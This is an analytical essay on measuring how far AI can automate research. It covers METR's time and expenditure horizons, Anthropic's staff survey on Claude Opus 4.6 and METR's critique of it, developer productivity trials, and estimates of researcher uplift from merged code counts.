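Forecasters have proposed very different horizon lengths. METR's original paper extrapolated its trend to tasks that take a person a month. Second Thoughts complained that many readers took this as confirmation that AI able to replace most remote workers would arrive within five years, which the paper hadn't claimed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, at first required a horizon of three years and later cut this to one year.

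Lowering the required time horizon from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by only about six months if horizons double every four months, because the difference is 1.6 doublings. The required success rate matters more, so a forecast is incomplete without it. Opus 4.5's time horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter at 80% success than at 50%, a gap that would take over a year to close at the same pace.

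None of these lengths follows directly from the job. A junior researcher rarely works on one task for a year without talking to anyone. She asks questions about her assignments and shows colleagues early results, and they may tell her she has misunderstood the problem. Her year might consist of 50 assignments of about a week each, and her employer would expect her to complete nearly all of them.

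On this description, the entry-level researcher threshold calls for high reliability on week-long tasks. The logistic curve can translate that into a 50% horizon:

- **With the slope of Opus 4.5**, a model that completed 90% of 40-hour assignments would have a 50% horizon of about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. For 95%, the horizon would have to be about 6,200 hours, or three years.
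- **With the steeper slope of Mythos Preview**, the same success rates would require only 360 and 760 hours, or about two months and four and a half months.

So a requirement of one to three years is about what a gentle slope implies for someone who reliably finishes a week's work. But this calculation uses the part of the curve that METR's data constrain least, and the answer changes by as much as eightfold depending on the slope. No single horizon can represent the job until someone has directly measured success rates of 90% or more on week-long tasks.

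METR's time horizons may also overstate how much expert work a model can do, because they are based on how long tasks take skilled programmers who are new to the problem. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR understood that an expert in the field could often do the same task much faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon covers only 1.6 hours of work for an employee who knows the code. The gap should be smaller for a new junior employee, who also has to read everything for the first time, and should grow as she gains experience. A model might therefore match an entry-level researcher in her first month but fall behind within a year, unless it can also remember and use what it learns on the job.

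Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR's group of human testers as very small and biased towards METR's peers. If the testers were slower than experts by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be unaffected. The trend would be wrong only if they lagged experts by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones. That is quite possible, since knowing the surrounding code presumably saves more time on a large project than on a small repair.

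### From software tasks to a job

Even with the right people and enough long tasks, METR would still be measuring success at software tasks. Witkin argues that these tasks are too unrealistic to show much about whether models can replace workers, and the differences he lists between them and real work come from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which makes the tasks less open-ended. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

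A junior researcher at an AI company faces all four difficulties. To test whether a new data filter improves a model, she has to decide what counts as an improvement, because there is no automatic check. Another team may change the training code while she is working. She has a limited share of the cluster and can't try every setting. Launching the wrong run on Friday evening may waste a weekend of computing time. A model could do all the coding in this project well and still handle these difficulties poorly.

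Data from inside companies suggest the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The essay concludes that the benchmark charts are "badly misleading" about AI's present abilities.

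However, its comparison mixes several effects. If experts are ten times faster than METR's testers, that alone would reduce the discrepancies to about fourfold and threefold. The benchmark figures are also converted from index scores, not measured directly. And the gap is much less striking at a 50% success rate, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. The remaining gap probably reflects the difficulty of working with vague goals and shared code, which is what matters when judging whether a model can automate AI research.

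*The latest AI scaling graph* questions whether human time measures difficulty at all. People and models find different things hard. A person needs hours to search a thousand pages of logs for one kind of error, while a model may need a few minutes. The same model may fail to judge whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, which an experienced engineer can decide in seconds. Time horizons work as well as they do because longer tasks in METR's suite have generally been harder for models too. That relationship could easily be weaker in a research job, where some of the most consequential decisions take very little time.

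Short horizons were still convincing as rule-out evidence, despite the suite's defects. A model that failed half of all one-hour software tasks couldn't have replaced a junior researcher, because the job requires writing software and METR's clean tasks are easier than real ones. A long horizon doesn't show whether the model can do the rest of the job, and neither does a pass on any other rule-out test.

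### A horizon in dollars

METR has also tried measuring an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers get the same improvement for the same money. The agent gets more improvement than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes salaries, the agent's running costs and the computing time for experiments. The measure doesn't rely on human time or pass-or-fail scoring.

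METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model that each further 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

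Six models then worked on an already highly optimised version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could go into the project in principle, though many weren't very original.

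These are poor results by METR's break-even standard, but Anthropic's current substitution test allows its models to cost up to five times as much as the staff they replace. A 1% gain for $10,000 costs four times what METR estimates people would charge, and a 1.5% gain for the same price costs 2.7 times what they would charge. If METR's very uncertain estimate of human costs is right, both models would have been cheap enough for the threshold on this one task. The same comparison on a problem where progress isn't measured in time would be far more informative about a research job, but METR would first have to decide what a 1% improvement means there.

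## The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's employees know what the company's junior researchers do, so one way to find out whether a model could do that job is to ask them. In February 2026, a survey of 16 employees was the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold. Five of the 16 at first said that the model could already replace a junior researcher, or probably could within three months.

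### From benchmarks to opinions

Anthropic had also surveyed staff about earlier models, but only those who used Claude heavily. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it set two conditions for ruling out the threshold. Most respondents had to think the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and most had to think it made them less than three times as productive.

Ryan Greenblatt thought this rule was too lenient. He argued that if a quarter of the staff believed the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, yet the model would still count as below the threshold. He also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions and make sure respondents had used the model for more than a week or two.

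Greenblatt still believed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but mostly because of METR's time horizons, an assumption that the model wasn't a big step up from its predecessors, and guesses about how Anthropic had run its tests. From Anthropic's published evidence alone, he would have been much less sure. He thought it would be fairly reasonable for Anthropic to admit that it was making a best guess and no longer giving outsiders much assurance.

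Anthropic's automated tests were even less useful for Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a suite of research tasks, some based on scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's own researchers. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level machine-learning code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast.

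The model fell short on a few tasks. For instance, when asked to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the harder checks, below the pass mark of 90%. But Anthropic judged most of its automated tests saturated and based its decision mainly on the survey.

### The question and the first answers

Anthropic asked respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level (L4) researcher in their own area of work, given three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets it work as an agent). Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought replacement was likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

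Allowing for improvements made sense, because scaffolding can change what a model achieves. The 427-fold speed-up came from an experimental scaffold, while the best result with Anthropic's standard one was 190-fold. But the allowance also meant that respondents had to forecast how good the tools might be in May, as well as judge the model they had in February. Some of their experience was with unfinished versions of that model.

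This time, Anthropic deliberately included people from its general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It reasoned that the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so asking only them could exaggerate how far automation had spread. But it acknowledges that people with little experience of a model can't have a well-informed opinion of it.

Anthropic didn't decide in advance how many yes answers would put the model over the threshold. It says only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company. It is unclear whether five out of 16, or 31%, counts as many. That share is more than the quarter that would have worried Greenblatt, although the first answers would still have satisfied the majority rule on replacement that Anthropic had applied to Opus 4.5.

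### Five conversations

Anthropic then contacted all five people who had given a higher answer. It had some reason to, since several of them seemed to have contradicted themselves by also answering that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had raised their own productivity very little. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

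One of the five had never directly put the chance below 50%, which came out only when METR checked Anthropic's claims. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published count inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and the sixteenth hadn't answered the question.

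Checking contradictory answers is good practice, but Anthropic checked only the answers that suggested higher risk. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a more experienced researcher or assuming that the tools wouldn't improve. Respondents also reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished week-long L4 tasks in less than a day with some human handholding. Anthropic should also have followed up with anyone who reported this but answered "unlikely". It could have clarified the question and sent it to all 16 people again, which would have taken each of them a few minutes.

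METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the five conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure, and it classed the problem as minor.

### Zero out of sixteen

If the 16 respondents had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, 0 yes answers out of 16 would give a 95% upper bound of about 17% on the share of all technical staff who would say yes. This is because, if 17% would say yes, the chance that 16 randomly chosen people all say no is 0.83^16, or about 5%. The table gives the corresponding 95% upper bounds for other ways of counting the answers.

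| Way of counting | Yes answers | Share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 31% | 55% |
| After follow-up, non-answer counted as yes | 1 of 16 | 6% | 26% |
| After follow-up, non-answer left out | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18% |
| After follow-up, non-answer counted as no | 0 of 16 | 0% | 17% |

The follow-up makes a very large difference to the result, while the missing answer makes a modest one at most. If a model that met the threshold would convince half the staff, a random sample of 16 would still contain five or fewer yeses about one time in ten, so the first answers are only weak evidence against having such a model. Under the same assumption, the chance of no yeses is 1 in 65,536. Almost all of the survey's apparent strength came from the five follow-up conversations, so the one-sided checking looks more serious than METR's rating suggests.

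Even these figures are too precise, because Anthropic didn't choose the 16 respondents at random, and colleagues who use the same model and discuss it don't form independent opinions.

The more basic problem is that 17% is a bound on the share of people who hold an opinion, not on the probability that the model meets the threshold. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic would have reported the same zero as if they had all put it at 1%. But a 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months doesn't clearly rule it out. Surveying 300 people could bring the bound on the share down to about 1%, but it still wouldn't separate these two cases. METR rated the coarse answer scale a significant issue and the small sample a minor one, and the arithmetic supports that ranking.

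### Failures that staff notice

Anthropic argues that measuring a model's effects on real work could be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than building a fixed set of tasks. The respondents' comments support this better than their votes do. Respondents noted, for example, that Opus 4.6 missed the implications of a change when the tests didn't cover them. A benchmark that scores a model by running tests can't detect this kind of failure because it counts passing the tests as success, but the engineer who maintains the code discovers it when something else breaks.

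Respondents also thought that the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. They thought it couldn't independently manage a week-long task with the usual amount of ambiguity, and didn't understand the company's priorities well enough to make tradeoffs.

These comments describe what staff had seen, whereas the main question was partly about tools that didn't exist yet. They are also relevant to the word "fully" in the threshold, because they describe ordinary parts of the job that the model couldn't do. Separately, from internal use of its coding product, Claude Code, Anthropic found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is arguably stronger evidence than the vote, but the system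 card gives no count of the tasks.

The comments were mixed. Several respondents felt that the model had enough "raw power" for L4 work but was held back by poor tooling and a lack of context, though they expected fixing this to take significant effort. Anthropic called its case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model, and thought it highly likely that near-future models could cross it.

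The verdict made little practical difference for Opus 4.6. A model past the threshold needed a certain level of security and the affirmative case about misaligned models. Opus 4.6 already had that security, and Anthropic was already preparing a sabotage report to the standard required for the affirmative case. Taking these precautions whatever the verdict was a sensible way to handle weak evidence, and it also gave the company less reason to want a particular answer. Anthropic relied on the survey much more heavily when it used it again later that month.

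### METR's criticisms

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the third version of its policy, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was "very low". It argued, using the survey as its primary evidence, that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and wasn't very close to doing so. METR reviewed this argument in March and April and didn't think the evidence supported the conclusion.

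Some of METR's criticisms concern how Anthropic presented the survey to staff. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is its name for the next tier of safeguards, and told respondents in the opening line that their answers would be a main input into deciding whether the tier applied. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities of a junior researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor people towards understating the model's abilities. It rated the framing a minor issue, though the table's label comes close to supplying the answer.

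METR was more concerned about whether anyone could answer such a question well. Its own trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that people who had used a model only briefly could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools. Employees may know the job but not the model, and knowledge of either is less useful when they must also allow for three months of possible improvements.

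Even if every respondent was right, a question about whether AI can replace researchers doesn't measure how much it speeds up their work, and that uplift can be large even if AI replaces nobody. Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to consider the risk low. METR replied that AI progress could still speed up massively if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the overall direction.

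METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI R&D as an early proxy for automated research in general, which assumed that AI R&D would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, which might compare AI with human experts in each dangerous field.

### Recommended changes

To fix the coarse scale, METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people give any percentage. Percentages would be much more informative. If 15 people answered 1% and one answered 60%, the average would be nearly 5%, and Anthropic would have good reason to find out what that one person had seen. METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and a clearer description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

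None of these changes would make the respondents better forecasters. Anthropic could test how well they forecast by also asking them to predict things it can check three months later, such as whether the model will finish a particular week-long project with the tools available by then. Greenblatt's proposal after Opus 4.5 would rely less on forecasts. He wanted Anthropic to test the model on tasks that take a person a week or two and that the company's junior researchers can complete fairly reliably.

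METR also recommended looking at data other than surveys, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research. Anthropic already tracked how much extra computation an older model would need to match a newer one. Its best estimate in February was that progress had been relatively steady over the previous year, but it had little confidence in this estimate.

METR wrote two versions of its review. One assesses the risk report as Anthropic published it, and the other anticipates two corrections METR expected: disclosing that one respondent never directly answered the threshold question, and restoring the word "modest", which the report had left out. Staff had answered a question about modest improvements to scaffolding, so without that word the survey seemed to rule out more than it covered. METR advised readers to use the original version.

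Under the terms of what METR describes as a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future developers to be able to redact its reviews but not block them, which seems right, because a developer that can block unfavourable reviews can leave the public with only the favourable ones.

### Agreement for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own evaluations of the model. By then the public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately shared analyses of internal use, capabilities-index results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not enough by themselves.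 With only the original risk report, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Greenblatt had taken much the same view of Opus 4.5.

Their agreement is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but doesn't make the survey a good test. Part of METR's evidence came from months of public use, so it didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision before the release. If a company uses a model only internally, it never gets that evidence. METR also limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview.

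Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold later in February, and the substitution test it introduced in April would be harder to assess with a survey. An engineer can judge whether a model could do a junior colleague's work in her own area, but she is much less able to judge whether Anthropic's models could replace every research scientist and engineer at the company, because she never sees most of their work. Anthropic would have to combine answers from every area, and a confident "no" from any one area would matter more than the average. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff answered informal polls on a different question, how much faster the latest model let them work.

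## Productivity trials, staff estimates and code counts

In an earlier METR test, people were bad at estimating how much AI sped up their own work, though this seems easier than judging whether it could replace a colleague. METR has since tried a larger trial and a more careful survey, and one of its researchers has tried to infer the speedup from the amount of code Anthropic produces. These methods are all meant to measure researcher uplift, and they share the difficulty that people with AI do different work as well as doing their old work faster.

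### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers who contribute to large open-source projects listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as bugs to fix. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

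The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without). But they misjudged the difference AI made, even after many hours of using the tools.

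Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they already knew most of the information an assistant could have provided, and the slowdown was worse on the tasks they knew best.

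The slowdown result is now dated. The models are old, the sample was small (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well help on newer or less familiar code. The gap between the perceived and measured effects is still relevant because METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people. That gap was also one reason METR (2026) distrusted Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

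### Why METR couldn't repeat it

In February 2026, METR (2026) published raw results from a second trial, which had started in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals, from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, both include zero. METR doesn't consider either figure a reliable estimate.

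The trial was difficult to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because being randomly assigned to do them by hand would be so painful.

Holding back a few tasks like these can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI reduces her total from 56 hours to 20, but if she submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

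Participants were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who ran several agents at once often did something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but treats the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

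The refusals are some evidence of a large speed-up, but people may also want to keep a tool because it makes work easier. One participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In the 2025 trial, some programmers said AI made the work take less effort, and many kept using Cursor even though AI was slowing the group down.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. An AI company could also require its researchers to take part, which would stop the keenest AI users from dropping out. But the company would lose research output when people worked without AI, and it would lose more as models improved. The trial would also leave out tasks that nobody would attempt without AI.

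### Speed and value

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but its result depends heavily on the question. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, about a fifth of them researchers outside academia, how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI and how much more their work was worth with it, whether to them, their team or their managers. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

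Two different estimates of how much AI helps a researcher can both be right if one measures time saved and the other measures the value of the work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI she does the same work in 25 hours and spends the other 15 on an interactive dashboard and tidying up. These extras would have taken 80 hours by hand, but they are worth only as much as 20 hours of work on the project. Her week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. Its value equals 60 hours of her old work, so her uplift is 1.5.

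Value is much closer than time saved to what the thresholds are about, but it is harder to estimate. METR (2026) also estimated time saved, using records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It estimated that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, since someone who works 13 times as fast on selected tasks probably doesn't produce 13 times as much value.

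Survey respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is suspiciously close to the speedup that participants in METR's first trial perceived in the same months. Those participants thought AI saved them 20% of their time, which corresponds to working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so some may really have gained 1.3x, but their estimates may also reflect how helpful AI felt at the time.

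Other details suggest that the answers are too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this person had gained more in quantity than in value.

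Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative. Respondents seemed sincere, since the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak support, though, because the employer gets most of the benefit.

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity, who have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile, about value. A manager can see whether a team is finishing more projects that matter, but sees less of the daily work and may have approved the AI budget.

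### What Anthropic's staff estimated

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. According to Anthropic, the question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so in principle the estimates exclude dashboards they would not otherwise have built. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it found the overall claim plausible.

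In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55x. He believed that the Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He wanted to know exactly what the company had asked and how long people had spent answering.

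By October, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated an average productivity gain of about 12x. The Indian Express reports that this was double the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from interviews and from the informal polls that METR treated as very weak evidence.

The change between polls would be more informative than any single answer if the same people misjudged AI's effect in the same way each time. But the respondents probably differed, because the March poll covered research teams and the October figure is for people who used one particular model. In METR's first trial, programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, 4x would really be 2.7x and 12x would be 8x. The error could also have grown, because better models make it easier to do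 a lot of low-value work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave no figure of his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Counting code

A company can count the code its staff produce instead of relying on their estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had imposed a "2x mandate". At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. Changes that reversed earlier ones rose only 1.4-fold, so these figures show no sign that the code had become much worse.

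The company managed this partly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the total number of pull requests rose 1.8-fold, the number that no person reviewed rose about fivefold. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout. After the mandate, a developer's AI-written changes took 22% longer to go through than the same developer's other changes that month. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve changes automatically, which shortened the wait for human review in many cases.

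*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, but they made fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had written the code. A line of code that a company accepts in 2026 has therefore probably had less human attention than one from 2024. This contributes to the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe, and makes it risky to count them as equal.

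Lines of code can rise while the work slows down. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more code for a task of the same expected length when they could use AI, but took 19% longer. Their lines of code per hour rose by about 24%, so an employer who counted lines would have concluded that AI was helping.

Anthropic's own count has risen far more than this. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged (added to the company's main codebase) eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

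### From code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to answer this in July 2026. He used the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for anything that takes two inputs to produce:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, then

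researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The exponent represents diminishing returns. Each time the amount of code doubles, output rises by 41%, and three doublings make 2.83.

This is more than the twofold limit that applies when nothing can replace the non-coding half of the job, because in the Cobb-Douglas formula extra code can partly replace other work. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in merged code is itself evidence for some replacement. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code and would have spent their time on something else long before merging eight times as much.

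Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, but this hardly affects the result. If code is a poor replacement, researchers soon have enough of it and spend less time coding. To have merged eight times as much code, they must have become more than 20 times as fast at coding, which leaves them many more hours for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers code nearly all day and need to be only about five times as fast to produce the same amount. The extra code is worth more in this case, but AI saves less time on each line, and the two effects almost cancel out.

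The table shows some of Kwa's results. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and higher when replacement is easier.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
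| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Anthropic could narrow this down by measuring the share of time its researchers now spend coding. Kwa considers the top row implausible because that share is surely more than 3.5%.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the two effects cancel best when the amount of code has risen about 7.4-fold, and 8 is close to that. If the increase reached 20-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4x for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x for an elasticity of 2. Code counts will become less useful for this purpose if they keep growing.

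The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he is quite unsure about it. The same eightfold rise implies an uplift of 1.9x if the share was 30%, and 4.3x if it was 70%. Anthropic's count also covers everyone who contributes code, not just researchers, so part of the rise may have come from people whose work has little to do with improving models.

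Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Uplift then falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. But none of these estimates includes AI's help with non-coding work. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Overall, Kwa judges that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2x, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate.

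### Why the uplift could be lower

The formula counts every merged line equally, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa found that finished changes by ten programmers from METR's first trial were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. His central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is that Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work. The real rise in output would then be 4.4-fold, and uplift in the version with routine and high-stakes code would be roughly 1.8x to 2.1x.

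He doubts that verbosity explains much more than that. Anthropic's code count was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. The newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones before them. But he notes that people who produce code this fast may stop reading it, and unread code can become bloated.

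The new code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. Claude did more useful work at Anthropic in April 2026, when it made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic also lists it as work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so the company evidently hadn't thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. The formula's diminishing returns account for some of this, but the real returns may diminish faster.

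Kwa's reasoning also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. He infers that the extra code must be fairly valuable because they would otherwise have done something else. That inference fails if they write code because it has become more fun. A company that orders its staff to double their output gives them an even clearer reason to produce changes of little value. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code.

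These problems compound each other. Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, told Kwa that an uplift of 2x was plausible but that Kwa was inferring too much from one number. Rush argued that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

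Kwa says at the start of his note that its assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did, and the note appeared in METR's *Notes* series, which is labelled "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". The note is still useful because it makes its assumptions explicit, and Anthropic has the data to check several of them. For instance, Anthropic could have engineers rate a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 without telling them the dates.

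### From uplift to overall speed-up

Anthropic's acceleration threshold depends on how fast AI progresses, not on how much its researchers produce. To get from one to the other, Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

research speed-up = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here means researcher uplift, and computing power means chips for experiments. If the supply of chips stays the same, an uplift of 2.83x makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5x. This may explain how Kwa can estimate an uplift above 2x even though Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's progress.

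Kwa treats 1.77 as the overall speed-up, but Greenblatt's own calculation has another step. The formula covers only research into better algorithms, which he thinks accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from using more computing power to train models, and researchers who work faster don't speed that up. The overall speed-up from an uplift of 2.83x is then

⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ ≈ 1.51

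and doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3x.

Greenblatt isn't sure about the exponent either, and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much it matters.

| Exponent for labour | Research speed-up from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double research speed | Overall speed-up from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
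| 0.3 | 1.37x | 10x | 1.24x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x | 1.51x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x | 1.71x | 3.7x |

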